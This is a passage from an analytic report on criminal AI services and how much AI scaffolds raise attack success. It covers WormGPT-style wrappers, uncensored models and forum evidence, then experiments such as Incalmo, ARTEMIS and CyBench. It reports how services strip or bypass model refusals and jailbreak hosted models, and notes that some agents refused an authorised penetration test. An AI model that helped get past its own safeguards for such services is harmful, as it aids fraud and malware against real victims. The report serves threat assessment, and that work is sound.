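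A lone attacker learns only from his own failures, and may not understand them. A seller with a thousand customers sees many more failures and can afford to hire someone who understands them. Once the seller has a fix, every customer gets it, including those who never noticed the problem. The better product brings in more money for the next fix. This raises customers' chances of success even if the seller never invents a new kind of attack.

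The clearest record of the loop comes from the market for crypters, tools that disguise malware so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 discussion threads from a Russian-language crime forum, dated from January 2020 to August 2025. A disguise stops working when antivirus companies learn to spot it, so sellers replaced theirs constantly, sometimes every day. One cheap service advertised a refresh every four hours. Sellers commonly guaranteed a disguise for three to seven days and replaced it free if antivirus software caught it sooner. Under such a guarantee, sellers learn from customers' complaints which disguises have failed and must replace them.

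The loop has limits. When many customers share one disguise, detecting it in one attack can expose the others, so a popular product can stop working sooner. Buyers who wanted to avoid this paid for a private version. The loop also works only if the seller wants customers to return, and many sellers didn't. Experienced forum members thought most crypter sellers were swindlers or did poor work. Moderators responded by requiring sellers to pay deposits of $500 to $1,500, and the forum encouraged buyers to pay through a middleman who held the money until the seller delivered. Jeannot and colleagues could see only what sellers advertised and what buyers said about it, so their study doesn't establish how well the disguises worked.

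### Rented denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters rent out these attacks through ordinary-looking websites, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people trying to knock opponents out of online games. Police have repeatedly shut down booters, so researchers can see what happens to attacks when a packaged service disappears.

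Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks by using decoy machines that posed as the misconfigured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and a rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions. Five such drops coincided with police action or related events. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods and four sets of attack data to study two later rounds of seizures.

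| Event | What it removed | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | A place to advertise and compare booters | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | The largest booter | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Seven working booters | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| First international wave, December 2022 | 48 booters | 20–40% fewer | About 6 weeks at most |
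| Second international wave, May 2023 | 11 booters | No clear change | None |

The HackForums closure is the most informative case for a study of wrappers. HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed a place where booters advertised, but every booter could keep operating as before. If the closure caused the drop in attacks, then being able to find a booter was a substantial part of what customers gained. However, police had arrested the alleged operators of a large booter the month before, which may explain some of the drop. Collier and colleagues also found the drops first and then matched them to events, and they are cautious about claiming cause and effect.

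A better comparison is the campaign that the UK's National Crime Agency ran from December 2017 to June 2018, using search adverts to warn British users that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on US targets continued to rise. The adverts did not disrupt the booters themselves, so they probably worked by putting off new customers, many of whom believed booters were more or less legal. The booters' simple paid websites may have helped give that impression.

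The effects of seizures faded mostly because packages are easy to rebuild or replace. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and some operators gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. The revived sites received 80–90% less traffic than the old ones had, but the number of attacks still recovered, probably through new booters or other methods.

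Someone who loses one booter can usually rent another, so a seizure measures only how much that booter added beyond its rivals. There could be far fewer attacks if nobody sold them at all, since booter customers seem to have little skill of their own. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a basic way to hide one's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

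### Ready-made tools without a service

Some packages come with no service. A phishing kit, for example, can be a ready-made copy of a bank's login page with code that collects the passwords victims type in, and a buyer can use it without speaking to its author. Exploit code that a researcher publishes online also comes without hosting, updates or support, so it should show what a ready-made tool adds by itself.

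Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study with Kenna Security, compared software flaws that attackers had exploited. Attackers exploited those with published exploit code nearly 15 times as much as those without, and at six times as many organisations. When the code came out before a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. The study covered 12 million computers and other assets at almost 500 organisations, according to SoS-VO's *Publishing Exploits Early Doesn't Encourage Patching or Help Defense, Data Shows*.

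But publication did not necessarily cause all those extra attacks. Researchers and criminals both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and affect popular software. Researchers may also publish exploit code because attacks have already begun. A fairer test would compare flaws that were equally attractive to attackers before anyone published code for them.

Other figures from the same research suggest that public exploit code is less decisive. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that most flaws with public exploit code showed no sign of exploitation. About two-thirds of the exploitation that the researchers observed involved flaws with no known public code, though many of those attacks don't require any. Published code can also be hard to use. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) gives the difficulty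 of reproducing published demonstrations as one reason so little research exists on them. Even working code takes more setup than a rented Blackhole server, which somebody else has already got running.

### The parts that resisted packaging

*Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) tested whether cybercrime had become a matter of buying parts off the shelf by checking whether the anonymous markets of the dark web were full of those parts. Buyers on these markets often purchase once from a stranger they may never deal with again, so a product has to work without much explanation. The study found that only some parts of cybercrime had become commodities in this sense. Van Wegberg's later thesis drew on six years of sales from eight markets. According to the Dutch-language magazine Computable, it concluded that aspiring criminals still faced considerable barriers,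 partly because not everything they needed was for sale.

The test is strict and would miss much of what this section has described. Booters sold subscriptions on their own websites, and Blackhole's developer rented servers and supported his customers. These products succeeded because the sellers kept dealing with their customers after the sale. The dark-web results are therefore good evidence that a beginner couldn't buy everything needed for a crime in one package, but weaker evidence against the usefulness of packaging in general.

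Even on anonymous markets, the seller mattered as well as the product, because buyers who couldn't test a product in advance had to judge the person offering it. *Go See a Specialist?*, by Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, starts from the observation that one listing can sell well while an identical one fails.

Crypter buyers needed even more from their sellers. Many ran continuing malware campaigns and needed a new disguise within hours whenever antivirus software caught the old one. Some gave up on the public services as too slow, too unstable or too widely shared, and advertised full-time jobs at $5,000 to $15,000 a month for someone to do the work privately. By contrast, a disguise for a single file could cost $5. The price gap suggests that the cheap package did not meet the most serious buyers' needs.

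Hughes and colleagues describe how early cybercrime tools were so hard to use that a side trade grew up in helping buyers set them up. Sellers later found it more profitable to combine the tool and the help and rent them out as a service. By this account, much of what looks like packaged software is the work of people helping buyers use it.

### What carries over to AI

The older markets support the view that a wrapper can spread harm widely without a change in the underlying technique, but they do not show that the wrapper matters more than the technique. The same team made Blackhole and Cool, which did the same job, but Cool cost about 20 times as much per month as a rented Blackhole server, and its main attraction was exclusive new exploits. Wealthy gangs evidently thought a better technique was worth paying for even when good packaging was already cheap. If an exploit kit's collection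 of exploits is the nearest thing it has to a model, this supports the view that the model is the bottleneck, at least for the most capable offenders.

The feedback loop should work well for AI tools too. A seller could watch where customers' attempts fail, improve the prompts or the automatic checks, and send the improvement to all customers at once, without waiting for a new model.

The biggest difference between an exploit kit and a model running in a scaffold is that the kit repeats a fixed technique. Blackhole failed against any visitor who had patched every flaw on its list. A model in a scaffold can read an error message and try something else, so it might need fewer updates from a seller and might cope with targets that no one had planned for. But a model is also less predictable than a kit, which its author can test against each version of a browser. A model may succeed on one attempt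 and fail on the next, which makes it harder to sell with a guarantee.

AI could also take over some of the labour that kept these businesses small. Collier and colleagues note that booters depend on people with mid-level technical skills to manage their servers, and that this work is tedious and low-status. An agent that could do it reliably would help the seller even if customers never used a model.

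Finally, it matters who can switch the product off. Several smaller booters disappeared when police seized Webstresser, apparently because they had been reselling its attacks. A criminal service built on a company's hosted model similarly depends on that company, which can close the account. A service built on an open-weight model has no supplier that can cut it off. Even Blackhole eventually reappeared when somebody used its leaked source code in a new round of attacks.

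## What do criminal AI services sell, and do they help their buyers?

Most criminal AI services rename an ordinary model that no longer refuses harmful requests and sell access to it. There is little sign that these services have enabled beginners to commit crimes they couldn't commit before. But the most thorough tests date from 2023, and accounts of newer services mostly describe what sellers advertise.

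### WormGPT and its first competitors

The best-known service, WormGPT, appeared in July 2023. According to Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, it reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model. Its creator claimed to have trained the model further on malware data. In August, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the creator had begun adding restrictions because customers were trying to make ransomware and phishing scams.

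*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, made to WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses in less than two months. That was good money for one programmer, though far less than the exploit kit Blackhole had earned a decade earlier. These sales are poor evidence that WormGPT worked, because the researchers paid for WormGPT and two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access to any of them. Other forum users had the same complaint about WormGPT.

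Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 commercial services. They also found 198 "projects", custom chatbots that people had set up on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT. They identified eight underlying models across both groups. Four came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and two were open-weight models without refusals.

When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, the three services that depended on them stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still running.

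Hughes and colleagues quote a forum post, apparently by the makers of a much-reported criminal chatbot. According to the post, the chatbot was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and anyone could get results as good or better with a well-known jailbreak.

### What the 2023 services could do

Lin and colleagues sent 31 malicious requests to each of the nine services, three times each. They checked whether the code they got back compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a program, and whether the phishing emails were easy to read. The table shows the seven services whose underlying model they identified, in some cases by comparing a service's answers with those of known models.

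| Service | Price | Underlying model | Code requests that produced compilable code | Email requests that produced a readable email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
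| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% |

Higher-priced services were not reliably better. The three services built on GPT-3.5 also got very different results, mostly because they differed in how often they produced any code. EscapeGPT returned code in the expected format for 78% of requests and XXXGPT for only 14%. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse such requests, so EscapeGPT was probably better at getting past the refusals. The researchers class the two Davinci models as uncensored, and the three services that used them scored within 13 points of one another on code. This small example suggests that the value of a wrapper that removes refusals depends heavily on whether the underlying model refuses.

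Some of the output was real malware. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that compiled and escaped detection, and judged that 26 could carry out some kind of attack. But the services failed a harder test, writing exploits for two flaws in call-centre software. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Sixteen of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. The researchers also tried 39 compilable exploits on deliberately vulnerable practice software, and seven succeeded.

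Phishing produced by criminal AI services was easier to spot than phishing from before GPT-3.5. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails and 69% of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants couldn't see sender addresses or web links, which people normally use to spot a fake, so they judged only the text and design.

None of these tests measured uplift, because nobody gave similar tasks to buyers with and without a service. The models are also several generations old. A thin wrapper around a 2026 model could write far better code and emails than any product in the table.

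### Free models without refusals

A criminal who wants a model that doesn't refuse can also download one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They labelled a small set of models and datasets, then used records of which models were derived from which to classify the rest. They counted 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. They checked 84 of these at random, and all were uncensored.

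The total overstates both the variety of the models and the criminal demand for them. About three-quarters of the uncensored models were compressed copies of others. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the most downloads, over 19 million, but it is a general-purpose model released without moderation, and people download it for many reasons. Developers advertised 3,446 of the models for erotic role-play and only 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

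Retraining models to remove refusals nonetheless works. In the researchers' tests, models that developers had retrained this way answered 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original models. These rates measure willingness to answer and are weak evidence of skill, since a weak model that never refuses can still write code that doesn't run.

The same study found 52 websites selling or giving away access to uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some hid where their models came from. For example, Muah.AI, a role-play service with subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, renamed two free models.

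On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings involving uncensored models. In 12 of them, experienced users explained how to set up such models at home, for people who wanted an alternative to services like WormGPT. This free help limits what sellers can claim to add. But forum users in Hughes and colleagues' study complained that models they could run themselves were slower, much less capable and demanding on their hardware.

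### Services on sale in 2026

Kriminal, which sells openly on the ordinary web, charges $12.99 a month for about 200 messages and up to $99 for about 1,800. Its seller told customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that it relies on other companies' models. The code that the site sends to visitors' browsers listed Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main engine, and models from Mistral and Meta for specialist jobs. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Grok 4.

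In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd notes that the evidence for other suppliers is weaker. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but it doesn't show how Kriminal obtained access, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that Claude was used. Even for Grok, the code and the answers agree on the company but not quite on the version, since the code lists Grok 3 models.

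Besides chat, Kriminal has web search, a place to run code, and a connection to ordinary coding software. ThreatDown analyzed the product but did not measure what a buyer could achieve with it. The seller's site advertises about 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages per user, which doesn't suggest heavy use.

Reports that summer and autumn described two other services. According to Paubox, MessiahGPT offers 50 free queries and plans from $8 a month, payable in cryptocurrency without an identity check. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes how its seller markets it to cybercriminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Luciferus is sold by subscription on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

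Reselling an ordinary model appears to be normal in this market. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks concluded that several later products using the WormGPT name probably ran on models from Mistral and xAI, according to CyberScoop. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one of them as apparently a set of instructions added to Grok. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that these newer versions share no code with the original WormGPT. It describes many smaller brands as short-lived shells or outright scams. At the cheap end of the market, criminals usually prefer free tools or stolen accounts for legitimate AI services.

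Much of this information comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. They have access to criminal markets that few academics watch, but they also gain when customers are worried. ThreatDown, for example, advertises its own report on its page with a warning that readers have six months to prepare. Trellix considers the debate over AI's effect on attacks "largely settled", and emphasises that the services it found have price tiers, support and regular updates. Those features show that people are trying to sell the services, but they don't show that the services work. FraudGPT also had a monthly price, and Lin's team paid and got nothing.

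Security companies disagree about how much of a threat these services pose, and not all of them exaggerate it. According to Sophos' *Devil's advocate?*, Luciferus's lack of restrictions lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, a manager at Check Point makes the same claim about criminal AI generally, while a Sophos expert says that scammers often target would-be scammers. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a review of one of the more ambitious products, advises readers to "watch, not fear" such tools.

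Sophos' *AI in the underground* shows that sellers use the AI label loosely. One advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established attack tool, with a new connection to Claude. Sophos considered this mainly a convenience for people who already knew how to use the tool. Since January 2026, its researchers have also seen more criminals trying to hire AI specialists, which suggests that the packaged services don't supply the necessary skill.

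### What cybercriminals tell one another

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence from users in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for words connected with AI and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

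They compared their findings with two imagined futures. In one, the "stand-alone complex", named after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do most of the work that specialists now hire one another to do, so one person can run an entire criminal business. Some human labour would remain, because improvised tools break and rival gangs would fight over the same infected computers and customers. But cybercrime would change as much as it did when crime-as-a-service arrived.

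In the milder future, "vibercrime", criminals use chatbots and coding assistants much as everyone else does. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and accepting the code the model writes. Skilled criminals save some time, and more beginners enter the market with fragile programs they don't understand. Criminals still make money in largely the same ways.

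Up to the end of 2025, the forums had changed less than would be expected under either scenario. Members were excited about criminal chatbots and often asked for free access, but they rarely discussed using them. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using them to learn or to build working tools. The scripts already circulating on the forums served beginners better. Someone who can download a working script gains little from a model that can write a new one, especially if he can't tell when the new one is wrong.

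Experienced programmers did benefit, mostly by saving time on routine code they could have written themselves. Many used ordinary AI products for this work, which doesn't require a jailbreak. The researchers found no credible accounts of models discovering new vulnerabilities or meaningfully improving malware. They also found no market for agents that could set up servers or manage a booter.

The clearest use of AI was in bulk fraud and other schemes that earn very little per attempt. People who fill websites with articles to earn advertising money used models to produce many more articles. Romance scammers used generated text, pictures and cloned voices to handle more victims or to make a few conversations more convincing. These businesses already depended on automation, so they could easily adopt a tool that made each article or message cheaper to produce.

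Even there, higher volume did not always bring higher profits. Website owners were partly replacing visitors they had lost to Google's AI summaries. Some scammers complained that victims had become suspicious of automated messages or now preferred romantic chatbots. Others still spent hours editing and managing accounts to avoid detection.

Guardrails, the safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests, seemed to slow people down. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to older open-weight models, whose jailbreaks keep working because the models never change. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the extra trouble discourages beginners and makes it harder to build a large business on a jailbroken model. They infer this from complaints and did not measure how many people gave up. Kriminal shows that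 a determined seller can still bypass guardrails, but the fact that people pay for this suggests that refusals do hinder them.

In January 2026, forum members began to adopt Claude as a coding assistant on a large scale, mostly for general programming within illegal businesses. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get useful results, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it. Many reported falling prices for software work. Everyone in the market now had AI help, so it gave nobody much of an advantage over competitors.

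### How much the forums can show

The study covers forums that anyone can join. It doesn't show what happens in invitation-only groups, large criminal organisations or government hacking teams, which have more money and skill. People who find a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

Hughes and colleagues answer that success would leave traces. Forum members gain status by showing off their abilities, and someone would normally start selling the method, or at least a guide to it. This argument is good for packaged tools, because sellers have to advertise to find customers, but much weaker for private use. The most serious buyers of crypters had already left the public market to hire their own staff, and a gang with a good AI system could also stay out of it. Recorded attacks are better evidence about such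 groups.

The selection of threads also affects the results. A language model chose 2,603 of the 3,203 threads in the main sample, and the researchers found that its choices made vibe coding look far more common than it was. They corrected for this by also reading 600 threads chosen at random or by topic. The model picked 548 of the 575 threads in the 2026 extension, so it shows less reliably what forum members were doing overall. Still, the sharp rise in coding with Claude is probably real, because a separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose quickly in early 2026.

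The findings are therefore strongest for the years before 2026 and for people with little skill or money. No success stories appeared in three years on forums full of people looking for easy income, which is hard to explain if criminal chatbots were giving them much uplift. This absence is weaker evidence about coding agents, which forum members had used widely for only about six months when the study ended.

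### What access and a brand add

A wrapper that supplies only access can get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. That may help a lot if the buyer would otherwise get nothing from the model, but they could also use a public jailbreak, a stolen account or a free uncensored model. Compared with those, a service like MessiahGPT mainly offers convenience and payment without an identity check. Buyers still have to know what to ask for, run the code and recognise mistakes, as the shopkeeper does in a plain chat. Buyers who pay a seller who never delivers are worse off than if they had not used the service.

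The WormGPT name helps sellers more than buyers. Anyone can put it on any product, so it can't indicate quality the way a seller's reputation did in older markets.

A few products are advertised as doing more. Trend Micro describes a part of Xanthorox that is supposed to turn a written request into a finished program, which would spare the buyer a step that many beginners fail at. Rapid7 describes BruteForceAI, which uses a model to analyse login pages and automate attempts to get in. In these products the model does part of the attack, so they could add much more than access. But Rapid7 warns against taking Xanthorox's marketing at face value.

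For the simpler services, most of the danger depends on the model. When a supplier releases a better model, the seller can improve the product just by switching to it. Evaluators can therefore anticipate these services relatively easily. Testing the same model with its safeguards off, and with web search and a place to run code, already covers most of what Kriminal sells.

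## How much does a scaffold add when the model stays the same?

In experiments on attack tasks, changing only the scaffold has raised success rates by 3 to 85 percentage points. The largest gain came from a system in which conventional software carried out the attack and the model only chose the next step, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from AI.

### Incalmo

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo to help models attack whole computer networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) first examines why models failed at this with only a command line and an expert's prompt. In the two networks the researchers studied most closely, 47–90% of the models' commands had nothing to do with a workable attack. The models also got 6–41% of the relevant tasks wrong, and one mistake could end an attack because later steps depended on it. Long command outputs made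 it harder for the models to keep track of a plan.

Incalmo replaces the model's command line with five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, search a computer for information and copy data out. The model writes short programs made from these tasks, and software with no AI in it works out the commands for each one. To reach another computer, for example, the software picks a suitable exploit from a library of known ones. The model reads the result and chooses the next task. It can also query a database of everything found so far and a route-finder that recommends what to attack next.

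The team built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers and gave each system five attempts at each network, with up to 75 minutes per attempt. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 networks. With the command line and expert prompt, it did so in 3. These totals include every network where at least one attempt succeeded. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and the command-line version did so on none. But Incalmo captured everything of value in only 9 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

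The gain did not depend on one particular model. With Incalmo, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each succeeded on six to nine of a subset of ten networks. Anthropic reports similar results for an earlier version with six models, which fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four. Without Incalmo, the models' only success was stealing one file.

### Whose uplift is it?

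Much of the expertise in these attacks was in the conventional code. Singer and colleagues tested this by replacing the five high-level tasks with 19 lower-level actions, while leaving the database and route-finder in place. All ten models then failed on all ten networks. When they kept the high-level tasks but removed the models' access to the database and route-finder, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

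The team also tried handing the execution back to AI. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet planning and AI agents carrying out every task, the system failed on all three networks tested. It succeeded on all three when AI handled only the movement between computers. The model could evidently do some of the work itself, but it still needed conventional software for the rest.

The 85-point gain compares the model with and without the toolkit, so it doesn't show what the toolkit could do without the model. The baseline without AI should include Incalmo's exploit library and route-finder. The missing test is to run the same toolkit with a simple non-AI planner, such as a program that works through the five tasks in a fixed order on every computer it can reach. If that program succeeded on 30 of the 40 networks, the model would add only 7 more successes, but if it succeeded on 3, nearly all the gain would depend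 on the model.

Singer and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They did test Caldera, a non-AI attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and several planning strategies. It largely failed, often attacking the machine it was running on. But Caldera used its own toolkit, so we can't infer from its failure how well a simple planner would do with Incalmo's.

A simple planner might do quite well. The number of networks on which each model succeeded differed by at most three across ten models of very different ability, which suggests that the planning was not very demanding. Some models also made mistakes that a plain program could avoid. They stopped after capturing one asset when the route-finder could have shown them others, and in one attempt Claude 3.5 Haiku infected all 15 web servers twice. A model should have more of an advantage on a network the toolkit wasn't designed for, but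 Anthropic says that the team built some of Incalmo's tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new ones. The simulated networks also had no active defences.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

Incalmo did much worse on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested it with GPT-5 on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Incalmo stalled during early scanning and found nothing, which the researchers blame on its rigid sequence of tasks.

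The study's main subject was the team's own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent hands jobs to sub-agents and writes tailored instructions for each one. A separate checker tries to reproduce their findings before submitting them. ARTEMIS also saves a summary of its progress and clears the rest of its memory, so it can keep working for many hours. The researchers scored each flaw by its severity and technical difficulty. With GPT-5 in every scaffold, the results were:

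| Scaffold | Score | Valid findings | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent, a simple security agent | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | Under 2 hours |
| Incalmo | 0 | None | Stalled early |
| MAPTA, a multi-agent security scaffold | 0 | None | Refused the task |

ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent but found only two more genuine flaws, so most of its lead came from finding more serious or difficult ones. Running times also differed greatly because the simpler scaffolds stopped on their own. Part of a good scaffold's job is to keep the model working, but an attacker could restart a simple agent many times in ten hours, which the study did not test. The study also ran each combination of model and scaffold only once.

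The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each for about ten hours' work. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat five of them and cost $18 an hour. A second version, which used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents, cost $59 an hour, scored 95.2 and came second overall. Changing the models inside ARTEMIS raised its score by 42 points, more than its lead over either Codex or CyAgent. Both the people and the agents had an easier time than real attackers would, because IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

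Part of ARTEMIS's advantage was that its models did not refuse the task, whereas Claude Code and MAPTA refused it despite using the same underlying models. A scaffold can evidently affect whether a model cooperates as well as what it can do, as EscapeGPT did for its buyers.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They had not expected a gain on single-machine tasks, because ARTEMIS helps a model organise a long job and adds no security knowledge. In a follow-up test on the live network, they gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. GPT-5 could apparently exploit these flaws but had not noticed them.

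### XBOW and GPT-5

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, made one of the best-known arguments that model tests miss what a scaffold can do. According to XBOW's account of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August 2025, GPT-5 was about as good as the older o3 at capture-the-flag tasks and could not solve any of OpenAI's cyber ranges unaided. A week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported much stronger results inside the company's platform. When GPT-5 replaced a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, the platform's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and it broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

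XBOW's comparison changed the model and kept the platform, so the 24-point gain is evidence that GPT-5 was better than the older models. XBOW credits its platform for the results, but to measure what the platform added, it would have to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark in a basic scaffold. It doesn't report doing so, and XBOW (2026) says it does not evaluate models in isolation. The 2025 post also omits the size of the benchmark and the cost of the runs.

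The two companies' results hint that the gain from a better model depends on the scaffold. GPT-5 was no better than o3 in OpenAI's tests, but de Moor and Ziegler say that GPT-5 improved their platform a great deal, while o3 had done little for it. OpenAI's set-up may therefore have missed an improvement that only appeared in a stronger scaffold, and OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds. But the tasks differed as well as the scaffolds, and XBOW has an interest in showing that models need its product. The results are also more than a year old and concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

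### Ordinary scaffolds on the same tasks

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) compared five scaffolds on 33 CyBench tasks, using the same model, alias2-mini, throughout. The model belongs to Alias Robotics, a security company that employs most of the team. Each scaffold had one attempt per task and the same time limits.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost |
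|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a small scaffold that a model helped write | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds sharing notes | 19 | $5,480 |

Codex solved as many tasks as Claude Code at a third of the cost. CAI came last, which may be partly because it has a smaller budget and stops after $10 or 100 turns. Still, Codex solved nine tasks that CAI missed, while CAI solved only one that Codex missed, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good.

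The combined system ran every scaffold except Mistral Vibe at once and let them share notes. The researchers conclude that the best scaffold is a combination of different ones, but the combined system also had four attempts at each task, so a fair comparison would give a single scaffold four attempts too. In a separate test with different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the tasks in three attempts. The four scaffolds solved 17 when run together without shared notes, so the notes may have added only two tasks, and the team ran each version only once.

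An appendix to the paper also lists scores that conflict with the main results, with 17 to 20 tasks for each of the four scaffolds, including 19 for CAI. The appendix may describe earlier runs, since the main results come from runs after the team had tightened its measures against cheating. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, give clearer evidence that an ordinary scaffold can matter a great deal. Their September 2026 benchmark has 60 tasks from 16 real programs. In each, an agent must construct an input that makes the program run a particular piece of code, a skill that people also need to find vulnerabilities. Agents had one attempt and up to 24 hours per task, and could check how close they were. Five models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold:

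| Model | Solved in Claude Code | Solved in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |

All five models scored higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, by 26 points on average. The gap varied enough to change the ranking, with GLM-5.2 scoring highest in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues excluded attempts that produced no score, so some of the Terminus 2 figures cover slightly fewer than 60 tasks.

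Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% of tasks in Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, but only 3.7% in Terminus 2, even though it made more tool calls there (a median of 242.5 per task, compared with 68 in Kimi Code). It did better still in Claude Code, a rival company's scaffold, and Qwen3.7-Max also did better in Claude Code than in its developer's scaffold. An evaluator who tests a model only in its developer's scaffold could therefore underestimate what an outsider could get from it.

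### When a more elaborate scaffold did worse

Adding more agents can lower the success rate if the design stops them from recovering from a mistake. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, April 2026) tested five designs with three models on 20 small vulnerable programs, once with the source code visible and once without. The 600 runs, 120 for each design, had the same tools and time limits. A run succeeded if the agent identified the flaw and proved it with a working demonstration.

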